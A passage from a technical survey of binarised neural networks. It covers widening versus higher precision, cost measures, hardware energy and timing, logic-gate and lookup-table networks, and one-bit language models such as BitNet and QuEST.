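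Mathematicians have since proved parts of this account. *Binary perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) showed that when there are few patterns per weight, a large connected cluster of solutions exists and an efficient algorithm can find solutions in it. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) showed that if an algorithm fixes the weights one after another and never revises them, its chance of ending at an isolated solution shrinks to zero as the neuron grows. The best of these algorithms provably works up to at least 0.327 patterns per weight, and none can go beyond 0.367. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) reports that no efficient algorithm is known to work near 0.83.

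None of these theorems covers a deep network learning from photographs. Such networks often have more weights than they need, which should make the search easier. The labels of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images contain about 330,000 bits of information, and a binarised ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Yet Smith and Islam's straight-through version learned only two-thirds of those labels, and a lack of storage can't explain the shortfall.

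Tran tried to steer training towards dense regions. The method finds up to 500 weights whose flips would raise the loss most, flips them temporarily, and calculates the next update with them flipped. This favours settings whose neighbours are also good, because the flips harm them least. ResNet-50 reached 69.72% accuracy on ImageNet with this method, 69.03% with BOLD's training rule and 68.97% with straight-through training. These networks had real-valued activations, and the three results lie within a point of each other, which again suggests that training goes wrong mainly when the activations are binary.

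### What better training has not recovered

Fitting the training images better doesn't always improve accuracy much on new ones. On CIFAR-100, freezing raised the fully binarised ResNet-18's accuracy on its training images from 66.6% to 83.2%, but its test accuracy rose only from 49.1% to 53.8%. A binary-weight version reached 99.9% on the training images and 69.5% on the test images, close to the real-valued network's 71.1%. Full binarisation hurts generalisation more than binarising only the weights does, and these experiments don't explain why.

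The effect of depth is also puzzling. The combined method made deeper networks more accurate on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 its accuracy still fell from 86.1% with ResNet-18 to 78.6% with ResNet-50.

Even with strong training recipes, a binarised ResNet-18 is still slightly less accurate than the real-valued one. But a training run gives only a lower bound on the accuracy a network can reach. To attribute the last few points to the binary format, we would have to show that no better setting of the weights exists, and 11 million binary weights have far too many settings to check.

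## Does widening the network recover the accuracy, and at what cost?

Widening a binarised network recovers much of the accuracy lost to binarisation. In the clearest case, tripling the width of a binarised ResNet-34 brought it within 1.2 points of the real-valued network on ImageNet. But real-valued networks also improve when they are wider, and the same memory and computation could instead be used for a network with two to eight bits. Which format is best for the same resources depends on how one measures them and on what the hardware can do.

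### Intel's wide networks

In 2017, Mishra and colleagues at Intel also gave every layer more filters, keeping the depth and training settings the same. This helped ResNet-34 the most.

| Width | Bits per weight and activation | Top-1 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32 | 73.59% | 1 |
| Normal | 1 | 60.54% | 0.03 |
| Double | 4 | 74.52% | 0.50 |
| Double | 2 | 73.32% | 0.27 |
| Double | 1 | 69.85% | 0.15 |
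| Triple | 1 | 72.38% | 0.30 |

Computation is measured as the number of multiply-add operations times the sum of the bit widths of the two numbers being multiplied. An operation on two 32-bit numbers counts as 64, and one on two binary numbers counts as 2. Tripling the width gives each layer three times as many filters, and each filter reads three times as many channels, so the number of operations rises about ninefold. The computation is therefore 9 × 2/64 = 0.28 of the original, close to the reported 0.30.

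A 32-bit baseline favours the binarised network. By the same measure, an 8-bit ResNet-34 of normal width would need only 16/64 = 0.25 of the baseline's compute, and 8 bits usually preserve nearly all the accuracy. In *QuIDE* (2026), for example, a ResNet-18 scores 69.76% before rounding to 8 bits and 69.36% after, with no retraining. The 8-bit network would need slightly less memory too, since the triple-width network has nine one-bit weights for each 8-bit weight. In Intel's own table, the double-width 2-bit network is almost a point more accurate than the triple-width binarised one and needs slightly less compute.

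These estimates depend on how computation is counted. In a shorter version of the paper from earlier in 2017, Mishra and colleagues estimated that a double-width 4-bit AlexNet needs 14% of the computation of the real-valued one. The later version gives 49% for the same network.

### Real-valued networks improve too

The main problem with the ResNet-34 comparison is that widening can improve the real-valued network too, as Intel's AlexNet results show. Doubling the width raised the binarised AlexNet's accuracy from 44.2% to 48.3% and the real-valued version's from 57.2% to 60.5%, so the gap between networks of equal width shrank only from 13.0 points to 12.2. The double-width binarised network was still 9 points less accurate than the real-valued network at normal width. Further widening didn't look promising, because the binarised network had already reached 48.0% at 1.3 times the normal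 width.

A third network, Inception, fell between these two cases. Its double-width binarised version scored 65.0%, compared with 71.6% for the real-valued original. Mishra and colleagues reported no widened real-valued ResNet-34, so their results don't show how large the gap between the binarised and real-valued versions would be at triple width.

*PokeBNN* (Zhang, Zhang and Lew, 2021) provides a better-matched comparison. Its network uses the layout of ResNet-50, with extra shortcuts around the binary convolutions and small 4-bit branches that rescale the outputs. The network scored 73.4% on ImageNet when binarised and 79.2% with 16-bit numbers. Doubling the width of the binarised version raised its accuracy to 77.2%, which recovered about two-thirds of the loss but was still 2 points below the 16-bit network, which was half as wide.

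In these experiments, widening a binarised network does not make it as accurate as a real-valued network with the same layout. It can still make it as accurate as a real-valued network that uses the same resources, since the double-width PokeBNN takes up 20.7 MB and the 16-bit version takes up 50.3 MB. An ordinary 16-bit ResNet-50 takes up 48.6 MB and scores 76.7%, slightly less than the double-width PokeBNN.

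The memory advantage disappears if the network has to grow much more than this. *BOLD*'s training method brought a binarised ResNet-18 to 66.9% without a teacher, but the network had four times the usual number of filters. It therefore had about sixteen one-bit weights for each original weight, and needed about as much storage as the original network does at 16 bits.

### Other ways to use the extra capacity

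Multiplying every layer's width by the same factor is simple but probably wasteful. In *Searching for Accurate Binary Neural Architectures* (2019), Mingzhu Shen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the number of channels in each layer separately. They reported binarised networks that matched real-valued accuracy with what they considered an acceptable increase in size and computation.

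Another option is to approximate real numbers more closely. ABC-Net, which Xiaofan Lin, Cong Zhao and Wei Pan introduced in 2017, replaces each set of real weights with a weighted sum of several binary ones, and does the same for the activations. Every binary set of weights is then combined with every binary set of activations. With five of each, one real-valued convolution becomes 25 binary ones, which is the upper figure that *BD-Net* gives for ABC-Net's overhead. Multiplying five-bit numbers one pair of bits at a time also takes 25 binary convolutions, so ABC-Net with five of each needs about as much arithmetic as a five-bit network, though it has more freedom in choosing the values that its five bits represent.

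*BD-Net* uses the same idea more sparingly, adding the outputs of two parallel binary convolutions. Each has its own threshold and scale, so the pair can represent three levels, where one convolution represents two. The name "1.58-bit convolution" refers to those three levels, but the weights are still binary.

The extra convolution is meant for networks like MobileNet, which save computation by using depth-wise convolutions. These apply a separate filter to each channel, so a three-by-three filter has only nine weights. An ordinary three-by-three filter that reads 128 channels has 1,152 weights, so errors in individual weights have more chance to cancel out.

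On CIFAR-100, networks with one, two, three and four parallel depth-wise convolutions reached accuracies of 54.9%, 56.2%, 56.8% and 57.5%. Adding a shortcut around a single convolution, which needs no extra weights, gave 56.9%, slightly higher than three convolutions without a shortcut. With both the shortcut and a second convolution, the network reached 58.3%.

The choice of layer also mattered on ImageNet. A half-width ReActNet with ordinary convolutions scored 60.7% using the equivalent of 31 million full-precision operations, counted the same way as for BNext. A version of *BD-Net* with real-valued depth-wise convolutions in its downsampling layers scored 65.3% with 33 million. Making this version 1.5 times as wide raised its accuracy to 69.4% with 65 million operations. The full-width ReActNet has the same accuracy but needs 87 million.

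### Several thresholds for the same sum

A neuron can also output more information about the weighted sum it has already computed. In 2021, BoolNet compared each activation with several thresholds, and *Beyond a Single Sign* (Gupta, Yayla and Kumar, 2026) developed a similar idea, BiTE, with more controls. With thresholds at −1 and +1, a normalised sum of −2 gives the bits (−1, −1), a sum of 0.3 gives (+1, −1) and a sum of 1.4 gives (+1, +1). A single threshold at zero would give the last two the same bit.

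BiTE sends both bits to the next layer as separate inputs, each with its own weight. If both weights are +1, the three levels contribute −2, 0 and 2. If the weights are +1 and −1, they contribute 0, 2 and 0, so the next neuron can respond specifically to the middle level. A three-level activation with a single weight can't do this, because its contribution always rises or always falls as the level increases.

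In a convolutional network, BiTE uses the thresholds in place of some of the filters. With four thresholds, a layer computes a quarter as many sums but still sends the next layer the same number of bits. Gupta and colleagues compared this with changing the width of a binarised VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. At about 4.6 million parameters, BiTE with four thresholds scored 88.9% and the conventional network scored 85.9%. With two thresholds and 14.4 million parameters, BiTE scored 91.2%, compared with 90.6% for a conventional network with 18.4 million. Eight thresholds were too many for the smallest network, which scored 85.3% with 2.3 million parameters.

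They also ran controls on a binarised transformer, BinaryViT, again on CIFAR-10, with three training runs for each version.

| Version | Top-1 |
|---|---|
| One threshold | 74.60% |
| Two learned thresholds, results averaged into one number | 75.33% |
| Two fixed thresholds, results kept separate | 75.63% |
| Two learned thresholds, results kept separate | 75.83% |

Keeping the results separate gained 0.5 points over averaging them. Learning the thresholds instead of fixing them added only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The 0.73-point gain from the averaged version is harder to interpret, because all the two-threshold versions also have an extra layer that receives a real-valued copy of the activations. Gupta and colleagues didn't test that layer with a single threshold. Even with this layer, the full BiTE model has slightly fewer parameters than the baseline.

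The gains haven't carried over to ImageNet so far. BinaryViT scored 59.95% with one threshold and 60.02% with BiTE in its first three layers, each in a single run. Using BiTE in the first seven layers lowered accuracy to 59.39%. Gupta and colleagues count parameters but don't measure speed or energy, so it isn't yet clear how much of the VGG-16 advantage would remain on a chip.

### One bit against two, four and eight

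The idea of using the savings from low precision to run a larger network dates back to the first binarised networks. *Understanding the Impact of Precision Quantization on the Accuracy and Energy* (2016) describes an enlarged CIFAR-10 network with power-of-two weights that lost no accuracy and used 36% less energy than the full-precision baseline. Finding the best format then requires a fair way to compare operations of different precision.

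Zhang and colleagues proposed multiplying the bit widths instead of adding them, as Intel had done. If a network performs n_ij multiply-adds between i-bit and j-bit numbers, its cost is the sum of

n_ij × i × j

over all the combinations of i and j that it uses. The reason is that multiplying an i-bit number by a j-bit number, digit by digit, takes i × j AND operations and roughly as many one-bit additions. A 16-bit operation therefore counts as 256, a 4-bit one as 16 and a binary one as 1. Compared with Intel's measure, this makes binary operations four times cheaper relative to 4-bit ones.

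The amount of computation reported in the table depends heavily on how operations are counted. The "linear cost" column uses an older convention that counts 64 binary operations, or 16 operations on 4-bit numbers, as one full-precision operation.

| Network | Format | Top-1 | Product cost (billions) | Linear cost (millions) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16-bit | 76.7% | 1,046.8 | 4,089 | 48.6 MB |
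| ResNet-50 | Mostly 4-bit | 77.1% | 71.2 | 263 | 13.1 MB |
| PokeBNN | Binarised | 73.4% | 4.2 | 58 | 6.2 MB |
| PokeBNN, double width | Binarised | 77.2% | 15.3 | 227 | 20.7 MB |

The double-width PokeBNN and the 4-bit ResNet-50 are about equally accurate. By the product measure, the binarised network uses 4.7 times less compute, but by the linear measure it uses only 14% less. It also takes up 58% more memory.

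Zhang and colleagues support the product measure with published energy figures for two generations of chips, which correlate with it at 0.99 and 0.95. Those figures cover only formats of 8 bits or more, so applying the measure to binary operations is an extrapolation, though the argument about adders makes it reasonable. The measure also leaves out the energy of moving data, which they list as an open problem.

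The two networks also differ in design and training. PokeBNN learned from a teacher for 750 passes through the data. A fairer test uses the PokeBNN design throughout. At normal width, raising its weights from one bit to four gave 75.2%, and raising its activations to four bits instead gave 76.8%. Both versions had a product cost of about 15. The double-width binarised network had almost the same product cost and scored 77.2%, so widening was the best of the three options, 0.4 points ahead of four-bit activations. Another obvious option is a half-width PokeBNN with four-bit weights and activations, which would also have a product cost of about 15, but Zhang and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

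Abdolrashidi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit*, trained ResNet-50 at nine widths, from half to double the normal width, with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Networks with 4 bits everywhere except the first and last layers, which had 8, gave the best accuracy for a given amount of compute. This held for both linear and product-style measures of compute, and the pattern for memory was very similar. At normal width, the mostly 4-bit network scored 77.1% and the 16-bit one 76.7%, so the 4-bit network needed no widening to match it. Abdolrashidi and colleagues think that the lower precision reduced overfitting. They left one-bit networks to future work, so their results don't show whether one bit is better than four.

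A 4-bit network needs to be trained at that precision, though. *QuIDE* rounds networks after training, which at 4 bits reduces ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy to 0.18%, barely above guessing. *QuIDE* therefore puts the best trade-off at 8 bits.

Earlier studies that included binarised networks found that no single precision was always best. Moons, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Energy Quantized Neural Networks*, trained many network layouts on CIFAR-10 at different precisions and compared those with equal accuracy. At 12% error, a binarised network needed 800 million operations, while a 16-bit one needed 80 million. The binarised network also needed 50% more storage than a 4-bit one.

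They then used a model of a small chip to estimate the energy per image. With 4 million bits of on-chip memory, a 4-bit network used half as much energy as a binarised one at 13% error, but at 11% error the binarised network used the least. With very little on-chip memory, binarised networks used the least energy at every accuracy, because their activations are compact and fetching data from outside the chip takes so much energy. With unlimited on-chip memory, 2-bit and 4-bit networks used the least.

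In *Accuracy to Throughput Trade-offs for Reduced Precision Neural Networks on Reconfigurable Logic*, Su, Fraser and colleagues (2018) estimated that a 4-bit operation takes up 5.4 times as much of an FPGA as a binary one, an 8-bit operation 15 times as much and a 32-bit operation 64 times as much. For AlexNet on ImageNet, 4 bits gave the best trade-off.

On MNIST, the binarised network needed 4,096 neurons per layer to reach 1.2% error, while a 32-bit network reached 1.0% with 512. The 32-bit network also used less memory, with weights taking up 29.8 million bits against the binarised network's 37.0 million. The binarised network still needed less computation, although it performed about 40 times as many operations, because each took only a sixty-fourth as much computation.

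### Speed and energy on real hardware

A wide binarised network saves time only if the chip handles binary operations much faster than 32-bit ones. Mishra and colleagues found that low-precision formats gave at most about a fourfold speedup on the Titan X, a graphics processor from 2016, because it had no direct support for formats below 8 bits. Tripling the width of ResNet-34 multiplies the number of operations by nine, so even with that speedup the binarised network would take more than twice as long to run as the 32-bit original. On an FPGA, binary operations were over 32 times as efficient as 32-bit ones, enough to make the triple-width network faster than the original.

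NVIDIA's later A100 did support binary operations. Abdolrashidi and colleagues list its peak speeds as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 1,248 trillion at 4 bits and 4,992 trillion for binary numbers. The binary speed is four times the 4-bit speed, which matches the linear measure. Under the product measure, it would be sixteen times the 4-bit speed. At these peak speeds, the double-width PokeBNN would take about 14% less time than the 4-bit ResNet-50.

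The time saved on a phone depends on how efficient the real-valued network already is. *BD-Net* includes timings from a Galaxy S21+ running on one processor thread. Binarising ResNet-18 with the ReActNet method reduced the time per image from 91.2 to 16.8 milliseconds. For MobileNet V1, the same method reduced it only from 29.3 to 27.7 milliseconds, because ReActNet replaces the depth-wise convolutions with ordinary ones. In one test layer, a binary ordinary convolution took 2.60 milliseconds, while a 32-bit depth-wise one took 0.96. *BD-Net*'s own network took 14.9 milliseconds with its depth-wise convolutions left at 32 bits, because the software couldn't run binary ones. The 11.1 milliseconds given for the fully binarised design is therefore an estimate.

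Chips made only for binary operations can use very little energy. Harary and colleagues built one that classifies 560,000 handwritten digits per second on 0.8 milliwatts, or about 1.4 billionths of a joule per digit. But its accuracy of 95.2% is low for MNIST, and they don't compare it with a 4-bit chip made by the same process.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Zeros Can Be Informative*. They ran a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, on four NVIDIA processors. All its activations were binary except around the first and last layers. Some layers allowed weights of zero as well as +1 and −1, which requires two binary operations for each weight. On average, the network was still 2.04 times as fast as a 16-bit version and used 3.54 times less energy. Some of this gain may come from their specially written code, since the 16-bit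 version ran on a standard software library. On the H100, the 16-bit version was faster than even a purely binary one, probably because NVIDIA had removed direct support for binary operations from that generation.

Allowing zeros in the weights greatly improved accuracy. Wu and colleagues scored the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect. For photographs of cars, the full-precision network scored 0.997, the binary one 0.662 and the one with zeros 0.981. For cell nuclei, the scores were 0.867, 0.434 and 0.817. Using 8-bit weights with binary activations helped only slightly more, giving 0.994 for cars and 0.823 for nuclei. Binary activations seem to do much less harm here than in AlexNet or PokeBNN, provided the weights can be zero.

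Wu and colleagues didn't test a wider purely binary network, which could in principle imitate zero weights by carrying each signal twice. In the layers that allowed zeros, training set more than 80% of the weights to zero on average, removing most of the connections in the original layout.

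## What if the network is designed as a logic circuit from the start?

A network designed as a logic circuit from the start is much smaller than a standard binarised network with the same accuracy. In 2024, one such network reached 86.3% on CIFAR-10 with 61 million logic gates, whereas a conventional binarised network needs about 1.8 billion. Real-valued networks still score higher, at about 94% on the same test.

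### Constantinides's conjecture

In *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks*, Constantinides points out that the usual way of turning a neural network into a chip separates two kinds of change. Rounding the numbers changes the function slightly but not the layout. Translating the operations into gates and simplifying the result changes the layout a great deal but preserves the function exactly.

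Neither step lets the designer accept a slightly different function in exchange for a much simpler circuit. Engineers also tend to round each weight separately, which keeps the rounded network close to the original. Their goal is correct answers, though, and a different rounding may be better for that.

Constantinides conjectures that the layouts of efficient networks will come to depend on the discrete representation of the activations as well as on the structure of the data, and that rounding and changing the layout will no longer be separate. He reasons that modern chips are very good at nonlinear operations with a single output bit, whereas the standard neuron computes a nearly linear function to high precision. He saw early signs of this shift in findings that extra depth or width can compensate for low precision.

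### Why fitting the examples is not enough

Binarised neurons are functionally complete, so some circuit gives the right answer for every training example. The difficulty is that many circuits do, and they can disagree about other inputs. A function of three bits has eight rows in its truth table. If the training examples settle five of them, 2³ = 8 different functions fit the examples perfectly. A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits, so 50,000 training images settle almost none of the truth table. Kim (2024), in *Towards Narrowing the Generalization Gap in Deep Boolean Networks*, likewise treats generalisation, rather than representation, as the main problem for networks of logic gates.

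Constantinides follows the mathematician Gilbert Strang in arguing that continuity is the key to generalisation. If a new input is close to a training example, its output should be close too. The Lipschitz constant measures this. A function f is k-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs a and b,

distance between f(a) and f(b) ≤ k × distance between a and b.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest k that works. Every function on a finite set has one, so for circuits the question is how small it is.

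A binary adder takes two n-bit numbers and a carry bit and outputs their sum. If the distance between two inputs is the total change in these three numbers, the sum can't change by more than this distance, so the adder has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The adder is a row of identical cells, one per bit position. Each cell adds two bits and the carry from the position below, then outputs a sum bit and a new carry. Suppose we keep the wiring but change what the cells compute, so that the sum bit is always 0 and the carry passes through unchanged. The incoming carry then reaches the top output bit, which has place value 2ⁿ.

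Changing the number encoding can do similar damage. The table shows a four-bit adder with inputs 7 and 8 when the carry-in changes from 0 to 1. The last row uses the original gates, but we read the output bits in reverse order, so 01111 means 30 and 10000 means 1.

| Circuit | Output with carry 0 | Output with carry 1 | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adder | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Same wiring, different cells | 0 | 16 | 16 |
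| Ordinary adder, output read in reverse | 30 | 1 | 29 |

The constant therefore depends on the wiring, the gates and the encoding together. This complicates training because changing one gate to correct one answer can disturb many others. Constantinides tried every combination of 100 possible functions for each of two cells in a tiny circuit, and only 376 of the 10,000 pairs kept the constant at 2 or below. He found six functions for one cell and ten for the other that stay within this limit in any combination, but what larger circuits built from such sets could compute is an open problem.

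A small constant isn't sufficient for good generalisation either. A circuit that gives the same answer to everything has a constant of 0.

### LUTNet

An FPGA is made of small lookup tables, each typically able to compute any function of six bits. There are 2⁶⁴ such functions, and a table used only to multiply two signs computes one of the simplest. In *LUTNet* (2019), Wang, Davis, Constantinides and colleagues tried to make better use of the tables.

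They first train an ordinary network in high precision, remove its smallest weights, binarise the rest and retrain. They then replace each remaining multiplication with a lookup table with K inputs. One input is the original signal, and the others are signals chosen at random from the same image window. The table's starting values partly make up for the weights removed earlier.

A table can't learn by gradient descent while its entries are bits, so during training each entry is a real number. A smooth formula fills in the values between the table's possible inputs. For two inputs, it can be written as

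g(x₁, x₂) = ¼[c₁(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) + c₂(1 + x₁)(1 − x₂) + c₃(1 − x₁)(1 + x₂) + c₄(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)].

When x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, every term except the second is zero, so the formula gives c₂, the table's entry for that input. After training, the sign of each c becomes the final entry.

On CIFAR-10, a binarised network pruned in the same way took up 2.08 times as much chip area as LUTNet with four-input tables. Both were within 0.3 percentage points of the unpruned binarised network's accuracy of about 84.5%. For AlexNet on ImageNet, the area ratio was 1.90. *LUTNet* (2019), a follow-up with the same short title, lets several operations share a table so that whole networks can fit on current chips.

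LUTNet saves area on counting bits, which takes up most of the chip, rather than on multiplication. When a chip lays out a whole layer at once, multiplying by a fixed sign adds no area, since it takes only a wire or an inverter that merges with the logic after it. LUTNet's tables take up extra space, but because each table computes more, the network needs far fewer of them and has far fewer bits to count. In the MNIST network, where neurons had only 256 inputs instead of 2,304, the tables took up more area than they saved.

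Six-input tables are more flexible than four-input ones, but at one level of pruning they were slightly less accurate because they overfitted. Two four-input tables also often fit into one physical six-input table, and one four-input version was 0.59 points more accurate than the unpruned binarised network while taking up less than half the area. This is good evidence that one-bit signals suit a layout with fewer nodes that can each compute more complex functions, although the comparison is only with other binarised networks.

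### Learning which gate to use

LUTNet starts from a conventional network, but Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, built a network without weights. Every node is a logic gate with two inputs, and training determines which of the 16 possible functions it computes. The wiring is random and never changes.

During training, signals can take any value between 0 and 1, and each gate has a smooth version. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. A node outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions, with weights that are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a node has inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 and currently gives AND a weight of 0.7, OR 0.2 and XOR 0.1. Its output is

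0.7 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.726.

Gradient descent adjusts the weights. After training, each node keeps only the function with the largest weight, here AND, and drops its 16 trainable numbers. The finished network handles only bits. In *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026), for example, a model with 49,024 trainable numbers becomes a circuit of 3,064 gates.

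Logic gate networks usually encode a pixel by comparing its brightness with several thresholds. With three thresholds, the codes from dark to bright are 000, 001, 011 and 111, so a slight change in brightness flips few bits. Constantinides had mentioned this kind of code as a simple but inefficient way to keep similar inputs close together. At the output, each class has its own group of gates, and the network picks the class whose group outputs the most 1s, so flipping one output gate changes a class's score by only one. The gates between the input and the output can still magnify small changes.

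Although these networks have no weights, they are evidence about binarised networks whose layout can be chosen freely. Each gate can be built from at most three binarised neurons, so rewriting the circuit as a binarised network at most triples its size, excluding the final count of votes.

### Accuracy and gate counts

Random wiring ignores the relationship between neighbouring pixels. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) replaces much of it with trees of seven gates. Each tree reads eight signals from a three-by-three patch and outputs one bit, and the network applies the same tree across the whole image.

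Deeper networks also needed better initial weights. With random ones, a node passes back only 10% to 20% of the gradient it receives, so almost none reaches the early layers. The researchers instead started every node with about 90% of its weight on copying its first input. Without this change, one network's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.2%.

The table compares their networks with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. The gate counts for the binarised networks assume a direct translation into logic, with roughly eight gates for each binary multiplication and addition.

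| Network | Type | Accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 2022 network | Logic gates, random wiring | 62.1% | 5.1 million |
| Convolutional, M | Logic gates | 71.0% | 3.1 million |
| Convolutional, B | Logic gates | 80.2% | 16 million |
| *FINN* | Binarised | 80.1% | 901 million |
| Convolutional, L | Logic gates | 85.0% | 29 million |
| *LUTNet* | Lookup tables | 85.0% | 1,290 million |
| Convolutional, G | Logic gates | 86.3% | 61 million |
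| XNOR-Net | Binarised | 86.3% | 1,780 million |
| First binarised networks | Binarised | 88.6% | 4,090 million |

At equal accuracy, the logic gate networks need 29 to 56 times fewer gates than the binarised ones. The three largest logic gate networks were trained with a neural network as a teacher, which may account for some of their advantage. Network B, one of the logic gate networks, classifies an image in 24 billionths of a second, about 1,900 times faster than *FINN*, although it ran on a larger chip.

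The comparison leaves out the more accurate networks, both real-valued networks and binarised networks with real-valued shortcuts. It excludes the latter because Petersen and colleagues estimate that a single floating-point operation takes more than a thousand gates. The best logic gate network in the table is about 8 points less accurate than the real-valued VGG-Small in the *SURGE* comparison and about 6 points less accurate than the best binarised version of it.

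Kim reports that logic gate networks outperform real-valued multilayer perceptrons while using fewer parameters. But multilayer perceptrons are a weak baseline for images, because their architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours.

### What is lost when the gates are fixed

Replacing each mixture with a single gate changes the network's function. In the 2024 convolutional networks, this had little effect by the end of training. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) found a loss of about 3% in a 12-layer network with random wiring, and larger losses in deeper networks. Nearly half the gates (49.81%) had not settled on any function, and their mixtures were about as spread out as they would be before training.

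To fix this, they add random noise to the 16 scores and use only the highest-scoring gate in the forward pass. The gradient still comes from the smooth mixture, so this is another version of the straight-through estimator. It reduced the loss from fixing the gates by 98% and left no gates undecided. But the network still scored only about 58% on CIFAR-10, so most of its shortfall must have another cause.

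*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that a node can also put nearly all its weight on one function when keeping only that function gives the wrong result. If 1,000 nodes each give the function "always 1" a weight of 1% and "always 0" a weight of 99%, their outputs add up to 10, which may be what the task requires. Keeping only the most likely function in each node makes every output 0, so the total drops to 0. Adding more nodes concentrates each node's weight further on one function without reducing the error.

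Fixing the gates before training ends helps because the network can then adapt. In Gerlach's tests on four networks, this raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points compared with waiting until the end. Fixing all the gates at once worked about as well as carefully choosing when to fix each one.

### Learning the wiring

If layout matters as much as Constantinides suggests, a network that learns its wiring should beat one with random wiring. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*. Each node begins with 16 random combinations of a gate and a pair of inputs. When one combination dominates, training keeps it and replaces the other 15 with new random ones. If the node settles without one dominating, training replaces all 16.

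With the same number of nodes, learned wiring raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by an average of 2.7 points. A network of 512,000 nodes with learned wiring scored 62.8%, slightly more than a randomly wired network of 1.28 million nodes. The researchers then replaced the seven-gate trees with single gates and fixed the convolutional layers one by one during training, much as Smith and Islam froze binarised layers. This network reached 72.1% with 1.09 million operations, while their version of the 2024 design needed 3.66 million to reach 71.4%. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) also reports that learned connections allow much smaller networks with similar accuracy.

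The best shape for these networks is less clear. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* finds that wide networks generally do better than deep ones with the same number of gates. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) presents a method whose accuracy keeps rising as layers are added, while that of older methods levels off or falls. But it doesn't show that adding depth is a better use of gates than adding width.

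Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that widening a convolutional logic gate network soon stopped helping, because many of the extra trees learned nearly the same function. They added a small circuit that chooses which group of gates to use for each image. This raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.6% to 13.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, where the binarised transformer DIDB-ViT scores above 60%. They also report 62.5% on CIFAR-100, which is surprisingly close to their result on the much easier CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that logic gate networks are still less accurate than convolutional networks and transformers.

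### How well does the conjecture hold up?

The conjecture is well supported as a claim about efficiency, at least for small images. Using the structure of the data helped: the convolutional network M was 9 points more accurate than the largest randomly wired network, and it used fewer gates. Designing for one-bit signals also helped, in both LUTNet and the logic gate networks.

The prediction that rounding and layout changes will merge has only partly come true. Training now chooses the gates and sometimes the wiring, so it changes the function and the circuit together. But after training, engineers still run a synthesis step that simplifies the circuit without changing its function. For the largest MNIST network of 2024, that step cut the number of gates from 3.2 million to 0.7 million.

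Constantinides attributes the accuracy gap to layouts designed for real numbers, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker. If these layouts were the main cause, circuits designed for bits should be more accurate than binarised versions of standard networks, but so far they are less accurate. This may be partly because they have no higher-precision layers or shortcuts, and because researchers have had only a few years to learn how to train them.

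None of these studies directly tests whether the best layout depends on the number of bits. A direct test would search for the best layout separately at one, four and sixteen bits, with the same training effort and hardware budget. Most of the studies instead compare one-bit designs with each other or with binarised versions of older networks, and the multilayer perceptrons that Kim uses as a real-valued baseline are too weak to settle the question. The results therefore show that some layouts suit one-bit networks better than others, but not how much of the accuracy gap with real-valued networks a better layout could close.

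## Can language models with one-bit weights match sixteen-bit ones?

Language models with one-bit weights can't yet match 16-bit models of the same size. The best score about 10% lower than 16-bit models with the same layout, though they need only about a fourteenth of the memory. Binarising the activations too lowers performance much more, and by one estimate a one-bit parameter is then worth about a fiftieth of a 16-bit one.

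### What "one-bit" refers to

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. When it writes an answer for a single user, the computer spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Smaller weights therefore make it faster, even if the activations stay precise. Most "one-bit" language models are binary-weight networks, not binarised ones.

Some language models described as one-bit don't have binary weights. Hongyu Wang and colleagues at Microsoft gave the original BitNet weights of +1 and −1 in 2023, but the weights of its better-known successor, BitNet b1.58, can also be zero. Three possible values take about 1.58 bits to store, hence the name. Both versions use 8-bit activations. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), Shuming Ma and colleagues reported that BitNet b1.58 matched 16-bit models of the same size, trained on the same amount of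 text, from 3 billion parameters upwards. This doesn't settle the question for binary weights, which can't be zero and so can't make a neuron ignore an input.

### Training with one-bit weights and activations

In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models whose main layers multiply one-bit weights by one-bit activations. The models follow the layout of Meta's Llama family and have 30 to 800 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers). The researchers also trained versions with more bits for comparison.

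Before rounding, their method multiplies both the weights and the activations by a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s divided by a constant. This mixes the numbers and spreads out unusually large ones. Suppose a neuron has the weights (5, 1, −1, 1). The best one-bit approximation keeps the signs and uses the average size, 2, as the scale, which gives (2, 2, −2, 2). The first weight is off by 3 and the others by 1, so the squared errors add up to 12. A four-by-four Hadamard matrix turns the same weights into (3, 1, 3, 3). The best scale is then 2.5, and the squared errors add up to 3. The matrix preserves lengths and angles, so applying it to both weights and activations leaves the weighted sum unchanged, apart from rounding.

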